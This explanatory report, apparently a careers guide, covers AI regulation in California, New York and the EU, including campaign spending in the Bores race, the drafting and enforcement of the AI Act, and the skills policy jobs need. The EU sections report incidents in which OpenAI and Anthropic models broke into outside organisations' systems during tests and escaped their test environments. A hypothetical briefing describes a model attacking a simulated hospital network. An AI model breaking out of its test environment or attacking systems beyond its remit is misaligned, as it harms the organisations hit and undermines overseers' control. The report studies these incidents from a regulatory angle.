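Much of the work now falls to agencies with little history of working on AI. California's Office of Emergency Services, better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, must collect incident reports from companies and the public and publish an anonymized summary each year. The technology department must review the law's definitions annually, starting by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, expected to need eight lawyers, analysts and other staff, at about $2 million a year. That estimate may be too high, because it included handling incident reports, a task that later went to the Office of Emergency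 Services.

Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a policy fellowship of about a year at the technology department for a mid-career AI expert. The fellow would be paid $90,000 to $110,000 to contribute to reports for the legislature and advise on frontier AI safety. Because the department is new to the subject, one fellow could have considerable influence on its recommendations.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, has broader powers. Its new AI office can write rules, ask for more kinds of reports and fine companies that fail to register, and the office's first staff will decide how much to use these powers. The Attorney General still has to go to court for the larger penalties. From 2028, the office must report to the legislature every year and may recommend changes to the law.

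### The threat from Washington

Federal preemption could undo much of this state work. In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to take control of AI regulation away from the states. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new law that overrides it.

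Congress seems less likely to override state AI laws than it did in June, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft, because the main federal proposals now leave stronger state laws in place and Democrats are about to take control. But any bill will need Republican votes in the Senate, and it may still have to include a limited override to get them.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Hochul's changes weakened that argument, at least for advanced AI, by making New York's law resemble California's. The RAISE Act also lets the new office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company would then follow one set of requirements and send New York a copy of its report. For someone considering a job in the office, a strong federal law might change the work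 without ending it, but a weak one that overrode state laws could leave the office with very little to do.

### The money in New York's 12th district

State AI laws also helped start the fight over campaign money. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants lighter regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said the network's founders were responding to Anthropic's growing support for state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The rival Public First network supports stronger safeguards and receives money indirectly from Anthropic.

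Both networks mostly spend through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. His Manhattan district is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who represents it.

| Group | Position | Amount | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $15.03 million | 1 December |
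| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | June |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | June |
| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | $2.01 million | 10 June |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.16 million | 1 December |
| Stand for New York PAC | For Lasher | $8.54 million | 10 June |

The figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big come from federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Think Big* (2026). Two more come from filings by Stand for New York PAC (2026) and Nuestro PAC (2026), and Campaign Finance Dashboard's *Micah Charles Lasher* confirms that Nuestro PAC opposed Lasher. The other two are press figures from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive, funded You Can Push Back, while AI workers and people with links to the AI safety movement funded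 DREAM NYC.

Most news reports gave a total of about $27 million, with roughly $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. They counted only the AI-related groups, before the last filings came in. The later filings bring the AI groups' total to about $29 million. With the two other groups in the table, outside spending comes to about $40 million.

Stand for New York PAC's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that the group, which was backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, had received $10 million by 3 June and had spent about $8.5 million a week later. Reports that Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher are therefore also slightly off, though the group may well have spent the rest before the vote on 23 June. Either way, Bores had more outside money on his side, about $23 million against $17 million or $18 million.

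Describing the race as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI also slightly oversimplifies it. Larsen and DREAM NYC supplied almost $6 million that did not come through Anthropic's network. On the other side, Brockman and his wife gave as individuals.

### What the Bores race shows about AI and voters

Bores lost to Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. Lasher was the favourite before Leading the Future spent anything, so the result is weak evidence that the industry beat Bores for writing an AI law. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had endorsements from Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. When the attacks began in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put Lasher's chance of winning at 61% and Bores's at 10%.

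The attack advertisements also barely mentioned AI regulation. City & State New York (2026) reported that they used Bores's old job at Palantir to link him to the immigration agency ICE, which is deeply unpopular in the district. Fortune (2026) reported that another claimed corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Leading the Future evidently did not think Manhattan Democrats would vote against someone for wanting to regulate AI. Voters who turned against Bores because of these advertisements were not expressing a view on the RAISE Act.

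Some people argue that the attacks helped Bores by making him famous. He got a lot of friendly national coverage, and the attacks provoked much of the spending in his favour. By the day before the vote, his odds on Kalshi had risen to 31% and Lasher's to 68%, so Bores seems to have gained mostly at the expense of the other candidates, who included a grandson of President Kennedy. National attention also does not always become local support. When Bores had raised about $2.9 million, only 12% of his donations had come from inside the district, and California had given more than any other state, according to Legis1. His campaign replied that he had raised the second-largest amount from local donors.

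The timing of the spending suggests that the late money for Bores did not achieve much. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that the PAC had spent $3.9 million by 9 June, so about $11 million came in the last two weeks. Polls in May already had the two candidates within four points, and Bores lost by about four. Perhaps he would have done worse without the late money, since the other side was still advertising too.

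My best guess is that the attacks hurt Bores with some voters and made him better known to others, and that neither effect was large enough to decide the race. We can't tell from the polls. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March each network gave the publication its own poll of the district, and that only Public First's had Bores in the lead.

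Lasher may not be less troublesome for Leading the Future than Bores would have been. He said in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues" from either side's AI companies. Rogelberg reports that he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores, but this may slightly overstate the similarity. Transformer lists his commitments as a national pause on building data centres, limits on government surveillance with AI, and insurance for workers who lose wages, none of which requires much interest in catastrophic risk. Bores had wanted independent safety testing of frontier models and possibly a kill switch.

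Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and many people think his defeat made Congress friendlier to that industry. There is little sign of the same effect on AI. Members of Congress introduced stronger bills after June, and Kovacevich thinks another battle like the one over Bores is unlikely. The effect on state legislators could be greater and harder to see, because nobody records the bills that legislators are too nervous to write. Super PACs on both sides have also spent money on state races (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

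### Wiener's win in San Francisco

Wiener had written a stricter bill than Bores, but neither Think Big nor Jobs and Democracy PAC reported any spending on his race. He beat Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi had endorsed. Chan conceded the day after the election, when Wiener led 55% to 44% with just over half the votes counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

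We can infer even less about AI's role in elections from Wiener's victory than from Bores's defeat. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* credits him with more than 100 laws, on subjects from housing to drug prices, and some wealthy technology leaders supported him. He campaigned on AI, and proposed taxing companies on the profits they make by replacing workers with it. But the AI story that probably reached most voters was about a chatbot parodying Chan, which his campaign launched in August. Many people condemned it as racist and sexist, and he apologised and took it down.

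The two races suggest that writing an AI law neither ruins a political career nor wins elections. Polling is consistent with a modest effect. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Voters might care far more about AI after a serious accident or a wave of job losses, and then a candidate with Wiener's or Bores's record would have an advantage that neither had in 2026.

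### What running for office takes

Both lawmakers had held elected office before they wrote their AI laws. Wiener had been a deputy city attorney and the chair of the local Democratic Party before he joined the Board of Supervisors in 2010 and the state Senate in 2016. He spent 16 years in elected office before reaching Congress, and AI was a small part of that career.

A candidate for an open seat in Congress has to raise money early. Twelve Democrats were running in Bores's district at the start of 2026, and the top four had each raised between $1.1 million and $2.2 million by then, according to City & State New York (2026). This money pays for the candidate's own staff and office, which super PACs cannot fund. Candidates also need endorsements from people who have known them for years, and convincing answers on subjects they may care less about. Bores had to talk about immigration, Trump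 and the cost of living as well as AI. He also had a child less than a year old at home.

Whether candidates can return to their job after losing depends on what the job is. California senators serve four years and Wiener was in the middle of a term, so he could have gone back to the state Senate. New York elects its Assembly every two years, at the same time as Congress, so Bores probably leaves office at the end of December. Most American federal employees cannot run in partisan elections, and British civil servants must resign before they stand for Parliament.

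A state legislature may be a better goal than Congress for someone who wants to write AI law. State campaigns are usually smaller, and one determined member can pass an important bill, as Bores did. In Congress, even H.R. 9363, the modest bill on CAISI, has stalled. When Wiener takes office in January, he will be one of 435 House members, with little seniority and no committee to chair.

### From campaigns to staff jobs

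Far more people work on campaigns than run for office. Junior staff organise volunteers, phone voters and help with events, while a few people with more experience write the candidate's policies and speeches. The work is temporary and the hours are long, but the candidate and senior staff quickly learn whom they can rely on. A new member of the House has to staff an office within a few weeks, and often hires people from the campaign first.

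Some political aides later run for office. Lasher was an aide to both Nadler and Bloomberg before he entered the Assembly, and Chan spent years as a community and legislative aide. Lasher's former employers became his most valuable supporters, which shows why early jobs matter.

One drawback of joining a campaign is that a losing candidate has no office to staff. Anyone who joined Bores because of his views on AI when his odds of winning were 10% took a big risk with their next job. Campaign experience is also fairly poor preparation for drafting laws. A volunteer who understands AI could reduce both problems by writing policy papers for several candidates, and would then have useful work to show whichever of them won.

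## The officials who wrote and now enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

European Union officials can order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model, a power that Scott Wiener gave up to get his California law signed. The European Commission's AI Office gained this power on 2 August 2026, along with powers to demand documents and test models. The AI Act, which grants these powers, covers every general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones. The Commission's first draft of the Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. National officials, parliamentary assistants and outside academics helped write the rules, and about 70 people at the AI Office now work in the two units that enforce them.

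### A late addition to the draft

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its drafters, led by the Commission lawyer Gabriele Mazzini, sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that screens job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. This suited products with a single purpose, but a language model can screen applicants, write code and answer medical questions, so it does not fit any one category.

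National governments were the first to deal with the gap. They negotiate in the Council, which a different country chairs every six months. In November 2021 Slovenia, then the chair, added an article that largely exempted the developers of general-purpose AI. France, which chaired next, proposed duties for them instead. By 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments had agreed that some of the strict rules should apply, but left the Commission to settle the details later.

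National attachés did much of this work. An attaché is an official posted to their country's office in Brussels. Attachés follow instructions from home and go through a draft line by line with counterparts from the other member states. Ambassadors and ministers deal mainly with what the attachés cannot settle. Attachés from the country chairing the negotiations have the most influence, because they write the compromise texts. The others can influence their own instructions, because their ministries rely on them to report what other governments would accept.

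The European Parliament took a tougher position after ChatGPT was released. Its lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In June 2023 Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of large models, including one to reduce foreseeable risks.

Members of the European Parliament follow many subjects, so their assistants handle a lot of the detail. The assistants draft amendments, look for wording that other political groups will accept, and attend the technical meetings where staff from the three institutions try to settle the text before the politicians meet. By their own accounts, Laura Caroli, who worked for Benifei, and Dan Nechita, who ran Tudorache's office, led the technical talks on the AI Act for Parliament. Like congressional aides, they had no vote and depended on one politician for their jobs.

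### The December 2023 deal

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came close to getting the binding rules removed. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued that strict rules would hold them back. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Parliament's representatives left one technical meeting early because the governments had reopened the question.

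Commission officials attend these talks partly as brokers, and they supplied much of the compromise. Under it, all developers of general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and those with the most capable models would have heavier ones. A code of practice would fill in the details. The three governments got a code, backed by the legal duties Parliament wanted. Benifei, Tudorache and Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister who negotiated for the Council, reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks.

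Under the Act, every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Staff probably chose that number, since few ministers are likely to have had strong views on it.

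### The experts who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to assess systemic risks but hardly explains how. The AI Office therefore chose 13 independent experts to chair the groups that would write the Code of Practice. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been the British government's only frontier AI researcher in early 2023. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies manage risk internally.

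Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to comment. AI Office staff ran the process and held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the Code. Campaigners considered these workshops an unfair advantage. The chairs decided what to change. In their third draft, they moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks companies had to assess to a list of risks to consider. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

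The Code requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risk is below that level. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to make a first report.

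Companies do not have to sign the Code, but signing gives them an accepted way to show that they obey the law. Companies that refuse can expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The chairs had unusual influence for people outside government. They spent less than a year on the job, and officials now use their text to judge the world's largest AI companies. But the chairs could only interpret duties that the negotiators had already put into the Act.

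### Inside the AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Lucilla Sioli directs the office, which is part of the Commission's digital department. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, is the commissioner responsible.

Much of the European AI Office has little to do with enforcement. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Four promote research, innovation and the use of AI in fields such as health, and the other two are Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety. The office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the compliance unit and 38 in the safety unit, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

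In June the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help these officials, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the office a formal alert about a model, which gives officials grounds to test it.

The AI Office's staff can build a case, but the politicians who lead the Commission make the final decision on a fine, so the office is not an independent regulator. Those politicians also have to manage relations with Washington. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

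### What an enforcement official does

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to work together in case teams. The technology specialists evaluate models and look for breaches, and the lawyers work out whether a breach has a basis in the Act. Operations staff track each company's promises and missed deadlines. Paralegals organise the evidence, which matters because a large company's lawyers will look for procedural mistakes.

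A case normally begins with a request for information. The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company must provide, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fortune (2026) reported that officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. Employees can report breaches to the office in confidence.

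The team then has to judge the company's account of the risks. If a company reports that its model cannot give much help to someone making a biological weapon, an official would want to know whether the testers had relevant expertise, tried the model without its safeguards, and kept trying after the first refusal. The Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so the official also has to decide whether the level the company chose is defensible. This is probably the hardest part of the job, and a lawyer or a technologist would struggle to do it alone.

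If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. When officials find a breach or a serious systemic risk, they can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

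Before the Commission decides on a fine, officials write up their preliminary findings and the company replies. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. EU judges can cancel or reduce a fine.

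The AI Office has strong legal powers but few specialists. AISI and CAISI have skilled testers, and companies have often given them access to models sooner, even though both bodies have little or no legal power. AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos by April, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that in May a Commission spokesperson said only that the AI Office would get access "if needed" once its powers began. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

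### Too few staff and slow hiring

In May 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later, it still had just over 125. It reached 145 around the time its enforcement powers began.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, gives several reasons. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed. That is good pay in most fields but far below what AI companies offer, and the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to raise it. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took months, so some candidates accepted other jobs. At least two of the office's staff had moved to AISI, which can pay more and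 hire from almost any country.

The office recruited some strong people early on. The first member of its safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But in autumn 2025 the unit still had no permanent head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that job had closed in December 2024. The Commission has since given the job to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. It announced his appointment in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), about 20 months after applications closed.

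Estimates of how many people work on enforcement vary. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares the number was about 35, and Stan (2026) counted 36 in the evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. These figures are close to the size of the safety unit alone, so they probably leave out the compliance lawyers. Even the higher figure of 72 is well below what critics want. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the two units. A report by Pour Demain, a non-profit, recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models by 2030.

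A small team could do a reasonable job if it concentrated on a few companies, as Touzet recommends. If ten companies made the models that matter most, the safety unit would have almost four people for each. But those people also have to develop tests and keep up with new models, which some of the companies release every few weeks.

Virkkunen has answered the criticism by saying that the safety unit has grown to over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She gave those figures to a Polish member of Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has also proposed 38 more staff. Fortune reported this expansion as already under way in July, but it depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

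The office's job advertisement, which closed in September, offered about 40 temporary posts over 2027. Contracts start at one year and cannot last more than six, so an official hired for a long AI case might leave before it ended. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine.

### From information requests to planned investigations

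The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office and 29 August may be when Virkkunen made the requests public. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

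By then the office also had real incidents to deal with. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Officials quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* said both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

The Commission still had incomplete information. In November Virkkunen said that it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the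 EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether there were signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or possibly in January. Some news reports had described the Commission as investigating the companies since October, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information. The formal investigations had not opened by 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were still studying the companies' replies.

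Critics disagree about what the office should do next. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss considers enforcement too weak. In November several non-profits and researchers urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act if necessary, including fines and withdrawal of models. But Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* against setting priorities based on headlines. If a few dozen specialists spend the winter on two hacking cases, they will have less time for risks that have not yet caused a scandal, such as biological weapons.

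### Whether the Act covers escapes from tests

The planned cases may depend on a sentence that negotiators included to protect research. It excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the model goes on the market. The attacks began during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to them, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

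A Commission official gave the opposing view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This aim is sensible, but the Act's wording only partly supports it. The exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and an attack on another company's servers happens in the real world. However, the Act defines such tests as planned trials to gather data about a system, and an unintended escape does not fit that definition well.

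The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. That duty would mean much less if it excluded everything before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could reply that Article 55 applies only to a company that has already put the model on the market, so the duty to consider the model's development begins at release.

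Much may therefore depend on which models took part. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in Europe at the time, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that the exclusion covered Sol. OpenAI would have a stronger defence for the other model, which was unreleased. Anthropic's position could differ again because, according to KultureGeek, a testing partner misconfigured its environment and gave the models real internet access. Officials would also have to decide how far a developer is responsible for a contractor's mistake.

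OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the attacks in July, a few days before the Commission gained the power to issue fines, although the duties had applied since August 2025. The companies might also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had that power. The office could avoid part of that argument by focusing on what they did afterwards, including whether they fixed their testing and answered its questions truthfully.

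## The skills these jobs use

In every case described so far, people had to explain a technical subject briefly to someone with the power to act on it. A lawyer in the EU's AI Office and an aide to a US House committee do very different work, but both need this skill. The people in these cases also had to get agreement from others who were free to refuse, such as AI companies, other departments or members of another party. They all needed to know procedure too, but little of that knowledge carries over from one institution to another.

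| Skill | Who relied on it | How well it transfers to other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, accurate writing | AISI's directors, whose four-page letter Andy Burnham quoted to MPs | Very well |
| Questioning a test result | AI Office staff who judge companies' own accounts of risk | Well, though some jobs need much more depth |
| Knowledge of procedure | House sponsors and staff who split a 269-page draft into bills | Poorly |
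| Negotiation | National attachés in Brussels; AISI staff seeking access to models | Well |
| Judgement under political pressure | Jay Obernolte, who withdrew his request for $100 million to protect his bill | Well, but it is hard to prove before getting the job |
| Earning trust across parties | Henry de Zoete, who worked for Conservative and Labour governments | Partly |

How much a person needs the trust of other parties depends on the job. A British civil servant needs the next government to believe that they gave the last one honest advice. A congressional aide works openly for one side but has to keep promises to the other, or nobody there will settle amendments with them before a markup. A special adviser can do the job with the trust of a single minister.

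### What employers ask for

British departments choose hiring criteria from the UK Civil Service's published *Success Profiles*, which cover ability, technical skill, experience, strengths and "behaviours", or ways of working. Recruiting managers pick the behaviours that suit each post. *Success Profile Behaviours* (2025), from the defence ministry's equipment agency, DE&S, defines "making effective decisions" as using evidence to give accurate advice and carefully considering the options and risks.

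The selection test for these jobs can be close to the real work. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, a March 2026 advertisement for a senior policy post, required candidates to write a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages on a current AI issue. The institute encouraged them to use AI, and planned to ask at the interview which model they had used, what prompts they had given it and what judgements they had made. This is a sensible test because a model can now write a fluent briefing in seconds, but the candidate still has to decide what the minister needs to know and notice what the model got wrong.

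The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not expect everyone to know both AI and government well. Its job advert *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* offered £40,415 for a junior official with a deep understanding of how advanced AI is built and how it could threaten national security. Government experience was only desirable. The strategy lead, paid £14,000 more, needed a deep understanding of Whitehall but only the ability to grasp technical material quickly. Both would help brief ministers, so AISI seems to care more about having both kinds of knowledge in the team than in each person.

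CAISI, the American testing centre, hired in a similar way. In February 2026 it advertised for a social scientist to manage its partnerships with AI companies. Applicants needed experience of negotiating formal agreements, overseeing the drafting of legal documents and building consensus on controversial matters. CAISI also wanted technical staff with a background in machine learning or software engineering, who would test models and explain the findings to officials. Even these technical jobs had basic federal requirements that included oral communication and customer service. Unlike AISI, CAISI asked applicants to certify that they had not used AI to write their answers to four short questions.

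US agencies used to let applicants rate their own skills, from no experience to expert. Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, complained in *Trust, but Verify* (2026) that nobody checked the answers. Agencies must now include at least one technical assessment, according to OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan FAQs* (2025). In March 2026, OPM extended its standard tests of general skills to more than 400 roles. These tests probably matter less at CAISI, which can hire for shortage occupations without ranking applicants.

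Some of the skills agencies want are hard to test. FedScoop's *OPM issues initial list of key skills for AI-related government jobs* reported that OPM had listed 44 general competencies and only 14 technical ones. An exam can measure some of the general ones, such as mathematical reasoning, fairly well, but probably not others, such as "political savvy".

The EU's AI Office recruits separately for each skill. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), for example, advertised for a lawyer in the office's compliance unit. A lawyer on one of the office's case teams can ask a colleague to explain a model evaluation, while an aide to a US House member often has no colleague who could explain it.

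### What people who have held the posts emphasise

People who have worked in government tend to talk more about relationships than about skills a hiring panel could score. Former congressional aides often rank communication and tact above degrees or specialist knowledge. Some warn that the blunt criticism common among researchers is unwelcome in Washington. 80,000 Hours similarly says that in the US government, people often settle decisions in informal conversations, and good ideas are not enough to succeed.

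Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, complained that standard interviews could miss technical talent. He was talking about recruiting researchers, whereas the congressional aides who thought such talent gets too much attention were describing jobs in which one person covers half a dozen subjects.

Both kinds of evidence are biased. People who lasted long enough in government to give career advice were probably good at the social side of the work, and may overrate its importance. Employers may underrate it, because they have to compare strangers in a few hours, and it is much easier to mark a briefing than to find out whether a candidate could get a hostile department to cooperate. The case for clear communication is the strongest, because employers and former staff agree on it.

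### Advice by Monday morning

Suppose AISI's testers find on a Friday afternoon that an unreleased model can break into a simulated hospital network, and the minister needs advice by Monday morning. The official or expert adviser writing it would probably spend Friday evening questioning the testers and arranging for another team to repeat the test. On Saturday the adviser would ask lawyers what the government can do and find out what the developer knows. On Sunday the health department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would need to see a draft. If they objected only after the minister had acted, the minister would have good reason to distrust the adviser's next briefing.

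The finished page might read like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | A model due for release on Thursday broke into a simulated hospital network and disabled its backups without human help. It succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. The developer's previous model failed all 10. |
| Confidence | High that the model can do this in our test. Low on how often it would succeed, because we have run only 10 attempts. We do not know whether it could beat a real hospital's defences. A second team will report on Tuesday. |
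| Options | A: Tell the developer and let it decide what to do. B: Ask it to delay the release by two weeks and strengthen the safeguards. C: Ask it to release the model only to vetted security teams at first. The NCSC can warn hospitals privately in each case. |
| Costs | A may expose hospitals from Thursday. B would cost the developer sales, and it may refuse. C would reduce the risk for longer, but choosing the teams could take weeks. A leaked warning could alert criminals. |
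| Legal power | None to delay the release. The developer gave us access voluntarily and could withdraw it. |
| Recommendation | Option B, with a private warning to hospitals today. Please phone the chief executive before noon. If the company refuses, we will advise you this evening on whether to go public. |

The adviser has to distinguish the model's performance in the test from the danger to real hospitals. A careless adviser might tell the minister that the model "can shut down hospitals", which nobody has shown. But an adviser who put three paragraphs of caveats before the finding might leave the minister unsure whether to act. The minister can also carry out the recommendation that morning without a new law. A special adviser might add a few lines on how the company, the press and the minister's colleagues would react.

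A regulator at the EU's AI Office would write a more legal document, because colleagues might later have to defend the decision in court. The section on legal power could take up half the page. There the official would have to identify which duty the developer might have breached and establish whether the model was already on the European market, because the AI Act may not cover a model that is still being tested. The options would be formal steps, from requesting information to ordering the model's withdrawal. The official would also note who had run each test and where the logs were. The recommendation might be to send a request for information on Monday. That is slower than a phone call, but the company could be fined for withholding the answer.

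A congressional aide would probably hear about the problem later, from the company or a journalist. The member could not order anyone to fix the model, so the aide would look for ways to press people who could. The member might ask CAISI for a private briefing, send the Commerce Secretary a joint letter with someone from the other party, or question the company at a hearing. The aide would reduce the finding to one sentence that the member could repeat accurately to a reporter. The drawbacks would be mostly political, such as annoying a committee chair who had not expected the letter. An aide who recommended the joint letter might also attach a short amendment in case the annual defence bill was still open to changes.

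### How much technical knowledge is enough

The "Confidence" line in the briefing depends on some basic statistics. With 4 successes in 10 attempts, the new model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. The older model failed all 10 of its attempts. If the two models were equally capable, 4 successes in 20 attempts would all come from the new one only about 4% of the time. So the adviser can be fairly confident that the new model is better at this attack, but not about how reliable it is.

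The adviser also needs to ask how much help the testers gave the model, whether they had switched off its safeguards, and whether older models could do the same thing. The last question was important in the export order against Anthropic, since much weaker models could write the same exploit code. It isn't known whether the officials who wanted the order had asked about other models, but an adviser who did not know to ask could easily have thought the danger was new.

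That episode is probably the strongest evidence that people in these jobs need technical knowledge. Another good example is the gap the AI Kill Switch Act left for tests that get out of control. Officials who cannot spot such problems may also have to rely on AI companies, which have their own interests, to point them out.

The best evidence that people without a research background can do these jobs comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its two directors were not researchers, yet they explained a technical subject clearly in their letter to the Prime Minister. When AISI advertised for a director in June 2026, it asked for a strong understanding of AI or proof that the person could gain technical expertise quickly. It put more emphasis on running a complex organisation, advising ministers and making important decisions on incomplete evidence.

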